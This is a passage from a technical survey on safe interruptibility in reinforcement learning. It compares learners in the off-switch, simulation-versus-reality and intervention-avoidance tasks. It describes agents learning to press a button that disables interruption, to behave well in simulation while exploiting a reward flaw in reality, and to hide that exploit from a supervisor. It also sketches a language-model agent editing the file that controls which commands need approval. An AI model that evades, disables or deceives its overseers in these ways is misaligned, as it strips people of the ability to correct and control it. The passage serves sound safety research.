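Langlois and Everitt compared four learners in the task where a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act in reality. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, but 10% of the time the environment sends it to the other so that it experiences both. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and an abort earns −3. The supervisor intervenes only in reality.

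They trained each learner 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given learner ended with the same policy. The last column gives the expected reward, calculated from the rules of the task without exploration:

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
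| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Like Q-learning, empirical Sarsa ranks exploiting above completing the task in both reality and simulation. But its backup for choosing reality uses the executed action, which is nearly always an abort. It therefore values reality at close to −3 and simulation at close to 1, and chooses simulation. If it completed the task in both places, it could choose reality and expect 1.8. Like the Q-learning agent, it started training with that behaviour and then abandoned it.

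The evolution strategy tests whole policies and favours those that earn more. It needed far more data than the other learners, but it found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in simulation but in the real world exploits the flaw.

Empirical Sarsa's avoidance also hides the problem from the supervisor. Under the final policies, the supervisor aborts 90% of the Q-learning agent's episodes but only 10% of the empirical Sarsa agent's, although both attempt the exploit whenever they reach reality. Anyone who judged the agents by how often they were overridden would think empirical Sarsa had learned to behave better. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

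### Who presses the off-switch button

In the off-switch task of Leike and colleagues, the agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The shortest route passes through a cell that interrupts the agent half the time. A longer route passes over a button that disables the interruption. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while the route over the button takes 12 steps and returns 38.

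Episodes last at most 100 steps, so an interrupted agent ends with a score of −100. The direct route therefore averages $(42 - 100)/2 = -29$, and pressing the button improves the average by 67 points. For an agent that ignores the interruption, pressing the button only wastes 4 steps.

Langlois and Everitt modelled interruption as replacing the agent's action. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy headed for the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not. For this experiment, the paper's main results give 100 million training steps and plot 15 runs per learner, but its appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million steps. According to the appendix, either all of a learner's final policies headed for the button or none did.

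The result for virtual Sarsa is less secure than the one for Q-learning. Late in training, virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose, and individual runs alternated between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this instability. The convergence theorem doesn't cover a fixed rate, so the fluctuation doesn't contradict it, but a designer who uses a fixed rate can't rely on the theorem either.

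Ignoring overrides has a drawback, since the two learners that did not press the button also damaged their own control over their actions in a companion task, Whisky-Gold.

In the off-switch task, Leike and colleagues measure safety by the agent's reward in episodes without an interruption, so an agent that detours to the button scores lower. They call this measure an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility and note that it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

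*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four language models on a text version of the task, without training them on it or telling them the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the safety measure, close to the 42 of the direct route, but the score was misleading because the model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. When the interruption stopped it there, it concluded that it had picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 in episodes limited to 50 steps, so it rarely reached the goal, and its score is little evidence of how it treats interruptions.

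### When avoiding interventions is the goal

Some robotics methods deliberately train an agent to avoid interventions. Their designers can't write down the true reward, so they use a supervisor's objections as the training signal instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied what such agents learn when the supervisor can only press an emergency stop. The learner receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise. Its behavior shows what avoidance looks like when an agent has no competing goal, although the learner isn't meant to be safely interruptible.

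The outcome depends on how much the interventions reveal about the task. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interventions. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, many policies avoid interventions, including many that never complete the task. Pronovost and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The policies with the fewest interventions form a face of the shape that these points make up. These policies may exclude an action that the supervisor never objects to, because it can lead to a state where an intervention is unavoidable.

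The veto in room $s$ is an objection only to taking X there. An agent that receives −1 for each veto and no other reward does worse by choosing L then X, but equally well with L then Y, L then N, R, or D followed by anything. The vetoes alone therefore give the agent no reason to prefer submitting to supervision over disabling it.

Pronovost and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among such policies. RLIF, an existing method by Luo and colleagues, avoids interventions and otherwise favours random behaviour. Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, usually learned from demonstrations, and penalises departures from it. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

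$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\bigr],$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference.

They tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. A trained expert policy stood in for the human. In most tests, the expert intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold $B$:

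$$\phi(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B.$$

A low threshold makes interventions more informative, because even small mistakes trigger them. The lander experiments used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF across the three tasks, and its advantage was largest when interventions were not very informative and the prior policy was good.

Avoidance was clearest under a rule that stopped the lander only if it was descending too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid interventions. RLIF kept the lander away from the ground, so it never landed, while RIFT learned to land by changing how the lander behaved near the ground. RLIF's solution resembles choosing R in the small task, since it also stays out of the region where the supervisor intervenes.

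RIFT could adapt even when the supervisor objected to how the expert landed. It approached more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

Pronovost and colleagues also made the interventions late or unreliable, then measured success with the supervisor removed:

| Interventions during training | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and on time | 62–66% | 99% |
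| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needless stops in 99% of otherwise successful episodes | 59% | 61% |

If a supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop, the override probability $\theta$ is only 0.01. The expected penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 0.01, but RIFT still learned to avoid such actions. An agent can therefore learn to avoid overrides even when $\theta$ is low, if it treats each override as a penalty and has little other reward to weigh against it.

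RIFT's advantage depends on what the prior policy contains. In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, a prior trained only to avoid interventions succeeded in almost half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that. Even with a useful prior, an agent can still learn to avoid supervision. Suppose a prior for the small task chooses L 90% of the time and R and D 5% each, and in $s$ proposes X 90% of the time. If the agent ruled out every course that risks a veto but otherwise stayed as close as possible to this prior, it would choose L 47% of the time and R and D 26% each. It would then disable the veto about five times as often as the prior did. The published experiments couldn't have revealed this effect because the robots had no way to disable the emergency stop.

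In a final experiment, Pronovost and colleagues removed the penalty for interventions but treated each emergency stop as a real ending, with no future value. The lander learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed, even though it should have kept to its prior policy without a penalty. They recommend the correction that Pardo and colleagues use for time limits, which adds the discounted value of the next state to the target.

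## Learners that maximise the return they actually receive

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods adjust a policy directly, instead of deriving it from a table of action values, and keep the changes that raise its return. In the 2016 two-state example, the policy with the highest return under supervision never leaves $s_1$, so a fully successful search would find a policy that does not meet the definition of safe interruptibility.

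Langlois and Everitt prove the general result (Proposition 1) that a policy maximises expected return under an override rule exactly when it is optimal for the task with that rule included. The proof only restates the definition of optimality, but the result covers every method that evaluates a policy by its total reward. An evolution strategy, for example, doesn't evaluate individual states or actions, so it cannot separate losses caused by bad choices from losses caused by a supervisor.

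In the small task, the possible courses of action have these returns:

| Course | No veto | $\theta = 0.1$ | $\theta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L then X | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D then X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L then Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At $\theta = 0.9$ a successful search disables the veto. If Y earned 0.9 instead of 0.6, it would be best to enter the room and propose Y. A return maximiser therefore has incentives both to avoid supervision and to adapt locally, and follows whichever loses it less return. If it always chooses D, its behaviour in $s$ no longer affects its score, so training stops shaping what it would do there.

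A learner that responds to every loss of control can also learn to avoid damaging its own controls. In the Whisky-Gold task, an agent that moves onto a bottle of whisky earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of the actions it chooses. The evolution strategy learned to avoid the bottle, unlike Q-learning and virtual Sarsa. A return maximiser treats a supervisor's override the same way as damage to its controls, because both lower its score.

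Langlois and Everitt note that direct return maximisation is relatively rare, because ignoring the structure of the task makes learning much harder. Their evolution strategy was also a local search, which can get stuck on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Such a learner therefore has an incentive to reach the optimum in the table, but may not reach it.

### Selecting among trained agents

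Developers often maximise return without using a policy-search algorithm. They may save checkpoints (copies of the agent) during training and keep the one that scores best, or train the same algorithm with several learning rates and compare the results.

Suppose a Q-learner in the small task starts with every Q-value at 0, and $\theta$ is 0.9. Before X has ever taken effect in $s$, the agent values L at 0.6 and D at 0.8, so it disables the veto and earns 0.8 per episode. Later, X takes effect, the value of L rises to 1, and the agent enters the room, as a safely interruptible agent should, but now earns 0.1 per episode. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint will keep the one that disables the veto, even though every Q-learning update was sound.

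Selection by return does not always pick the worse agent. In the task where a supervisor first simulates the policy, selecting by return would have kept the Q-learner's early, honest behaviour. But it still selects for performance under supervision, which is different from safe interruptibility. Scoring the checkpoints with the veto switched off would reverse the choice in the small task, since the later agent would earn 1 and the earlier one 0.8. Such tests would have to let X take effect, so they are possible only where X is tolerable or a reliable simulator exists.

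*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether an outer selection loop can undo a property of the learner inside it. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. The experiments involved no overrides, so applying the results to a veto is an inference.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 but raised its reward on the next step by 1. Constant cooperation averaged 0 per step, and constant defection averaged −0.5. The agent learned with a discount factor of 0, so it counted only the immediate reward and should have defected.

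It did so when it learned alone. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made cooperation more common. Population-based training favoured cooperators because they scored better, even though no individual learner was optimising its future reward.

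Krueger and colleagues suggest two ways an outer loop could produce cooperation. First, it may evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners consider. With an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last $T$ steps, instead of population-based training, cooperation appeared only if $T$ was greater than 1. Second, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago and is receiving the benefit. This correlation is the likely reason that population-based training produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single step.

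That correlation also misled Q-learning without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The environment's state was the agent's previous action, which the agent could not observe, so the usual convergence proof did not apply.

An outer loop around Q-learners under a veto would have a similar effect. It would copy any learner that happened to disable the veto and score 0.8, while the inner updates would pull the copies back towards L. The result would depend on how often the outer loop intervened.

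Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, but small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

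In the small task, swapping learners after every step would remove the reason to choose D, because one learner would lose the 0.2 and another would enter the unsupervised room. But it would also remove the reason to choose L, which gives no reward until the next step. The outer loop would favour R, which gives 0.7 immediately, even without a veto. Context swapping hides the benefit of disabling supervision by hiding every delayed benefit, including those the task depends on.

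### Policy gradients and the proposed action

Policy-gradient methods change the policy in small steps, using the actions taken in each episode. The simplest, REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it minus a constant $B$, called the baseline. The baseline reduces noise in the updates and, in ordinary training, leaves the average update unchanged.

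Under a veto, the effect depends on whether the learner credits the action it proposed or the one that took effect. Let $a_t$ be the proposed action at step $t$, $b_t$ the executed action, and $F(b_t \mid s_t,a_t)$ the supervisor's rule. From a given starting state, an episode has probability

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;F(b_t \mid s_t,a_t)\;P_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,b_t).$$

Only the first factor depends on the policy's parameters. Taking the gradient with respect to those parameters therefore leaves only the proposed actions:

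$$\nabla J_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (G_t - B)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J_\theta$ is the expected return with overrides in place and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The proposal probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is zero and the baseline drops out.

Crediting the proposed action thus gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the return under supervision. This requires no information about the supervisor's rule, or even about whether there is a supervisor. In the small task at $\theta = 0.9$, the updates push the policy in $s$ from X towards Y. Once the agent has learned to take X in the unsupervised room, they also push the policy in the start state towards D. An evolution strategy produces the same two incentives in a different way.

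The derivation assumes that the supervisor responds only to the proposed action and the situation. If the supervisor inspects the whole policy instead, $F$ also depends on the policy's parameters, and the update omits this dependence. An evolution strategy still captures the dependence because it compares only total scores.

### Crediting the executed action

Suppose the learner instead credits the action that took effect. When the supervisor turns X into N, the update now changes the log-probability of N. Since N earns 0, the average update in $s$ differs from the correct gradient by

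$$\theta\,\pi(\text{X} \mid s)\,B\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(\text{X} \mid s) - \nabla \log \pi(\text{N} \mid s)\bigr].$$

With a baseline of 0, the two methods agree. With a positive baseline, every veto counts as a below-baseline result for N, so the update lowers N but not X. The baseline, which should only reduce noise, therefore affects what the agent learns.

The effect can be large. Take a policy with one adjustable number per action, at $\theta = 0.9$, that has nearly stopped proposing N by choice and is deciding between X and Y. Following the average update leads to these results:

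| Baseline | The agent settles on X if it starts by proposing X |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.5 | more than 55% of the time |
| 1 | more than 10% of the time |

Otherwise it settles on Y. The best policy is always Y under the veto and always X without it, so for a positive baseline the update does not consistently optimise either objective.

Even an agent that settles on X is not safely interruptible. The supervisor never intervenes in the start state, so the agent updates normally there, and the return after L still includes the effect of the vetoes. The agent therefore estimates L's average return as 0.1 and learns to choose D. With a high baseline, it behaves much like empirical Sarsa.

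Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only on the three-action task whose override rule favours the actions that the policy rarely proposes:

| Learner | Probability given to the action worth 1 | Worth 0 | Worth −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The evolution strategy exploited the rule by mostly proposing the worst action, which made the rule execute the best one about 65% of the time. REINFORCE stopped proposing the worst action and earned even less than Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt say REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, but they leave a precise characterisation to future work.

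The baseline may be part of the explanation. If REINFORCE credits executed actions and starts with equal probabilities, the average update with a baseline of 0 leads it to propose the best action every time. If the baseline is the current average reward, the average update leads it to propose the best action about 67% of the time and the middle one 33%. Neither calculation gives the reported 51% and 49%, so other implementation details probably mattered too.

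### Recovering the uninterrupted objective

A policy-gradient learner can correct for the overrides with importance weights. It credits the executed action but multiplies the result by how much more often that action would have occurred without the supervisor:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(b_t \mid s_t)}{P_A(b_t \mid \pi, s_t)}$$

In room $s$, an executed X has a weight of $1/(1-\theta)$, which is 10 at $\theta = 0.9$. An executed Y has a weight of 1, and an executed N has a weight below 1 because most executions of N are vetoed proposals of X. To credit an earlier choice such as L, the learner multiplies the later reward by the weights of the actions in between. If the agent always proposes X, one visit in ten then counts as a return of 10 and the rest count as 0, so L averages 1. The weighted gradient equals the gradient of the task without overrides, and L again beats D.

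The average is correct, but individual estimates vary widely. To tell L's value of 1 from D's 0.8, the learner might need a standard error of about 0.1, which takes around 900 visits to the room. If a reward depends on five vetoed actions in a row, the weights multiply, so the one episode in 100,000 in which all five go ahead is weighted by 100,000. The same precision then takes about 10 million episodes.

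Designers could cap the weights to reduce this variation, but that would reintroduce the bias. With a cap of 2, L would average only 0.2, and the agent would disable the veto. The learner must also know the probability of each override, which a human supervisor may be unable to state. At $\theta = 1$ the method fails, because X never takes effect and there is nothing to reweight.

Q-learning needs neither the weights nor the value of $\theta$, because each update concerns one executed action and takes the rest of the future from the table. A policy-gradient learner can borrow this advantage by estimating action values with Q-learning and using them to compute

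$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid s)$$

in place of observed returns. This sum covers all the actions in the state, whichever one the supervisor let through. With correct values, it pushes the policy towards X in $s$ and towards L at the start. The values still depend on coverage, so a perfect veto remains a problem.

### Language-model agents whose calls are refused

Developers train some language-model agents with policy gradients to carry out tasks through tools, such as a terminal or an email account. A supervisor can refuse a single tool call while letting the agent continue. The model normally receives the refusal as a message, much like a tool error, and then selects its next action.

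If training then credits the text the model wrote, it credits the refused call and not the refusal, which comes from the environment. This matches the case of the proposed action. By inference from the derivation above, such training optimises the return the agent receives with refusals included. The agent would have the full incentive to respond to its supervisor, whether or not it reasons about supervision.

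For example, suppose an agent can update a database with one direct command, which the supervisor usually refuses, or through a slower approved procedure. Training that rewards finished updates will favour the approved procedure, as the designers presumably want. But if the agent can finish more updates by editing the file that determines which commands need approval, the same training will reinforce that edit.

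This might not happen if the reward penalises the edit or the model never tries it. A policy-gradient method only reinforces behaviour that appears in its training episodes, and a model may start training with a strong tendency to leave permissions alone. However, this protection depends on the starting model, and the update can reinforce even a single successful attempt.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found that reinforcement learning can widen the gap between how a language model behaves with and without oversight, though this depended largely on traits they had trained into the model beforehand. Their experiments did not involve refused calls.

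In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied supervised tool calls more directly. An agent chooses whether to act on its own ("play") or defer to a human ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee the agent. The human can override an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. A fixed, previously trained policy proposes the actions, so the only thing the agent learns is when to ask.

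Both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. A return maximiser therefore has a reason to submit to supervision when asking prevents enough harm.

The experiment testing this used 144 scenarios, 114 for training and 30 for testing, in which an assistant uses tools on vague instructions. In one, it has to give guests access to a smart lock without being sure who is on the guest list or how long they should have access. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human, each learning separately by policy gradient. The training used importance weights to correct for random exploration, not for overrides.

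Over 10 runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models also learned to be selective:

| Situation | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The result shows that policy-gradient training can teach a language model to invite supervision when the reward favours it. It provides little evidence about how an agent behaves when a supervisor refuses its calls against the agent's choice, because the game doesn't allow such refusals. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to isolate what makes an agent defer. They also acknowledge that tests with real human overseers are still needed.

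Their first theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. The two players' incentives must be linked through a shared function, and being asked must not itself benefit the human. If their rewards are identical, the theorem follows immediately because any gain for the agent is also a gain for the human. If each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human may lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4, which could outweigh many small interaction costs.

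A designer could apply the same approach to the small task by penalising the agent for avoiding supervision. At $\theta = 0.9$, an extra penalty of more than 0.2 for D and more than 0.1 for R would make L followed by Y the best course, so the agent would enter the supervised room and propose an action the supervisor allows. It would still not be safely interruptible, because it would have learned to propose Y. The designer would also have to revise the penalties whenever the rewards or the veto changed.

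An agent may also seek overrides if it benefits from them. In a simpler experiment by Overman and Bayati, an agent crossed a grid in which lava had appeared on its usual route. When the agent asked the human and the human chose to oversee, a random safe action replaced the agent's own. The agent learned to ask where this could move it onto a safe path that its fixed policy would not have taken. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent eventually asked on 28.2% of steps. This is sensible cooperation in a game designed for it, but an agent that seeks overrides for their benefits fails the standard of indifference, as does one that avoids them.

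## Overriding a subgoal or one part of an action

Q-learning can ignore a veto because each update concerns a single action that took effect. For many agents, one decision covers several steps or several controls. A warehouse robot may decide to fetch a parcel and take dozens of steps before deciding again, and a car sets its speed and steering together. A supervisor can cancel the robot's task halfway, or correct the car's speed without changing its steering. The learner then has to estimate the value of behavior that was partly its own choice and partly the supervisor's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers provide ways to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow.

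### Subgoals as options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave a widely used description of multi-step behaviors, which it calls options. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$. For example, an agent might start a door-opening option wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and end the option once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, one that lasts a single step.

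In this literature, "interruption" usually means that the agent cuts its own option short because another one now looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that switching in this way never lowers the expected return. In one navigation task, an agent needed 600 steps to reach the goal when it ran every option to its end, and 474 when it could switch early. The shortest possible route took 425. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends the result to agents that maximise their average reward per step. In *Learning to Interrupt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2018), a robot learns when to stop. These results don't show that an agent tolerates a supervisor who stops it, because the agent itself decides when to switch.

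### What a cancelled errand does to the values

The simplest way to learn about options is to treat each one as a single large action. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in $s'$, the learner updates

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected along the way.

Suppose a robot at a loading dock can fetch a parcel in three steps: into the aisle, up to the shelf, and a final step that picks up the parcel for a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the errand is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The robot could instead sort boxes at the dock, which is worth 0.6. Now a supervisor cancels half the errands when the robot reaches the shelf and sends it home with nothing. If the learner treats the trip home as the end of the errand, the entry for fetching settles at

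$$0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0 \approx 0.41$$

and the robot switches to sorting. It has learned to avoid the cancellation, even though the update is a form of Q-learning and takes a maximum over the next options.

The learner could instead end the errand's record at the shelf, as it would at a time limit, and use the value of the best option available there. If the robot can start fetching from the shelf, and the table has the correct value of 1 for doing so, the target for a cancelled errand is $0.81 \times 1$ and the bias disappears. But the shelf may not be one of the states where the fetching option can start.

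Closing the record at the shelf can also make cancellation look attractive. Suppose the robot could restock the shelf for a reward of 1.5, but only if it hadn't committed to fetching the parcel. The target for a cancelled errand would be $0.81 \times 1.5 \approx 1.22$, and the entry for fetching would average about 1.01. If sorting were worth 0.9, the robot would wrongly prefer fetching, which brings only 0.81 when nobody cancels it. The entry would be too high because it includes the value of restocking, which the robot can choose after setting out only if the supervisor cancels the errand.

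### Learning inside an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, introduced a form of Q-learning that updates option values after every step. When action $a$ takes effect in $s$ and leads to $s'$, the learner updates every option that would have chosen $a$ in $s$, whichever option was running:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\,U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\right]$$

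$$U(s',o) = \bigl(1-\beta(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

$U$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ under way. If the option's own stopping rule would let it continue, the learner uses the option's value in $s'$. If the rule would end it, the learner uses the value of the best available option. The supervisor's decision to cancel doesn't appear in the target.

In the parcel example, a completed errand gives fetching a target of 1 at the shelf. The entry for the aisle approaches $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the one for the dock approaches $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. When the supervisor cancels an errand at the shelf, the first two steps still produce these correct targets. The step home doesn't match what the fetching option would have done, so it doesn't change that option's entry. Fetching keeps its value of 0.81, and the robot keeps choosing it over sorting.

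This only works if the learner compares each option with the action that took effect. A program that updated the option the robot last selected would treat the supervisor's step home as part of fetching. Setting $\beta$ to 1 whenever the supervisor cancelled an option would also be an error, because it would bring back the inflated value from the restocking example.

Sutton and colleagues prove that, given coverage, the method converges to the optimal option values whatever options the agent runs during learning. The proof covers options that choose actions deterministically and whose decisions depend only on the current state. Supervisors aren't part of the proof, but their cancellations only change which actions take effect, so the theorem applies to them if coverage still holds.

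The robot therefore needs experience beyond the point where the supervisor usually cancels, which is harder to get on long errands. If the supervisor cancels with probability 0.5 at each of ten points in an errand, only one run in 1,024 reaches the end.

However, the experience doesn't have to come from the cancelled option. In a 1998 experiment by Sutton and colleagues, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms and had eight options that each led to a hallway. It learned the values of these options by taking random single steps, without ever selecting one of them. A supervisor could therefore cancel every attempt to fetch a parcel, and the robot could still learn what fetching is worth if another permitted errand includes the same final step. In this respect, a perfect veto on a subgoal is less damaging than a perfect veto on an action. But if the supervisor objects to the final step itself,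 the robot can't get that experience from other errands.

Some options also depend on what has happened since they started, such as one that ends after 20 steps. Sutton and colleagues note that the agent must complete such an option before evaluating it, so it can't learn about the option step by step. A designer can often avoid this by adding the missing history to the state. If the state includes a step counter, for example, when the option ends depends only on the current state.

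Options that choose actions at random need another correction. Wan and colleagues multiply each update by the probability that the option being updated would choose the action, divided by the probability under the option that was running. An override makes the second probability wrong because it changes how often each action takes effect. Suppose an option chooses equally between actions worth 1 and 0.6, so the option is worth 0.8. If a supervisor replaces the better action with the other 90% of the time, the better one takes effect on only 5% of steps. When the option updates its own value, the ratio is 1 for both actions, and the value falls to 0.62. Dividing by the true frequencies of 5% and 95% restores 0.8, but the learner has to know the override probability.

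### Separating the two stopping rules

Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, distinguish the rule that ends options during learning from the stopping rule whose values the agent wants to learn. They show that the learned values depend on the first rule if the learner uses it in the backup. They also prove that ending options more often never lowers these values if the agent chooses the best option at each ending. The restocking example, where cancellations made fetching look better than it was, is a special case of this.

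Their algorithm, Q($\beta$), learns the values for a chosen stopping rule, regardless of how the options actually end. In one test, an agent moved along a chain of 19 states with two options, one leading to each end. Q($\beta$) learned the correct values across different combinations of actual and desired stopping rules, apart from an error caused by exploration.

Harutyunyan and colleagues aimed to speed up learning, not to supervise agents. Longer options spread information about rewards faster, but choosing more often leads to better policies, so most of the control experiments ran long options to learn about shorter ones. When a supervisor cancels errands, the agent must instead learn about long options from short runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues say learning may be less efficient this way. They prove convergence only for the expected update, and leave open whether an agent learning online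 from individual runs will converge.

### Changing the label on a subgoal

In some agents, a higher-level policy sets a target, such as a position to reach, instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. A lower-level policy then chooses the movements. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this design for a simulated four-legged robot. The lower level keeps learning, so the same target may later produce different movements, and old records become misleading.

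They solve this by relabelling the targets in old records. Before the higher level learns from a record, the program replaces its target with one that would make the current lower-level policy likely to choose the recorded movements. It compares ten candidates: the original target, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random targets near that change.

Relabelling resembles recording the executed action instead of the proposed one. Suppose the higher level sets a target of 10 metres in ten steps, the lower level moves 1 metre per step and stops at its target, and a supervisor freezes the robot after 8 metres. A target of 8 metres fits all ten steps, but the original target does not fit the last two, when the robot is still. The program would therefore credit the result to "move 8 metres" and leave the value of "move 10 metres" unchanged.

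This protection is less reliable than an exact record. The supervisor may impose movements that none of the ten targets would produce, and the program would still have to choose one of the targets. If it chose the original target, it would wrongly attribute the effects of the override to that target.

Another method, HAC, replaces the requested target with the state the robot reached, according to *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023). That label fits what the old lower-level policy did but may not fit what the current one would do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021), the higher level also receives a penalty when the lower level misses its target on a test run. The penalty discourages targets beyond the robot's ability, but if a supervisor caused the failure, it would discourage a target the robot could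 have reached.

Researchers still use relabelling, for example in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025). But no known study directly tests these methods under a supervisor's overrides, so their behaviour in that setting can only be inferred from how they work.

### Two cars on a narrow road

An override can also affect one of several choices made at the same time. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars that earn rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for driving too close together. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to do so when Bob's car is close behind.

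Bob's car can therefore increase its reward by following too closely, because Adam then stops braking and the penalty is small. If snow later makes the road dangerous, Adam can't safely slow down, even though nobody has disabled his brakes or ever overridden Bob's car. Bob's car has learned from overrides of Adam's car, so it isn't enough to give each car an algorithm that is safe when it learns alone.

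El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their condition on updates for such groups, and call the resulting property dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires coverage even as the override probability rises to 1, and each update must satisfy

$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\bigr) = P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\bigr)$$

where $Q^{(i)}$ is agent $i$'s table and $m$ is the number of agents. Overrides may change which action an agent records, but not what any agent learns from the record.

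### Recording everyone's action

Whether a group meets this condition depends on what $a_t$ contains. A joint-action learner records the actions of all the agents, while an independent learner records only its own.

Joint-action learners are safely interruptible if their learning rule is neutral and exploration provides coverage. A neutral rule doesn't use $\theta$ in its update, and its records don't depend on $\theta$ given the state, the joint action and the tables. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but standard Sarsa is not.

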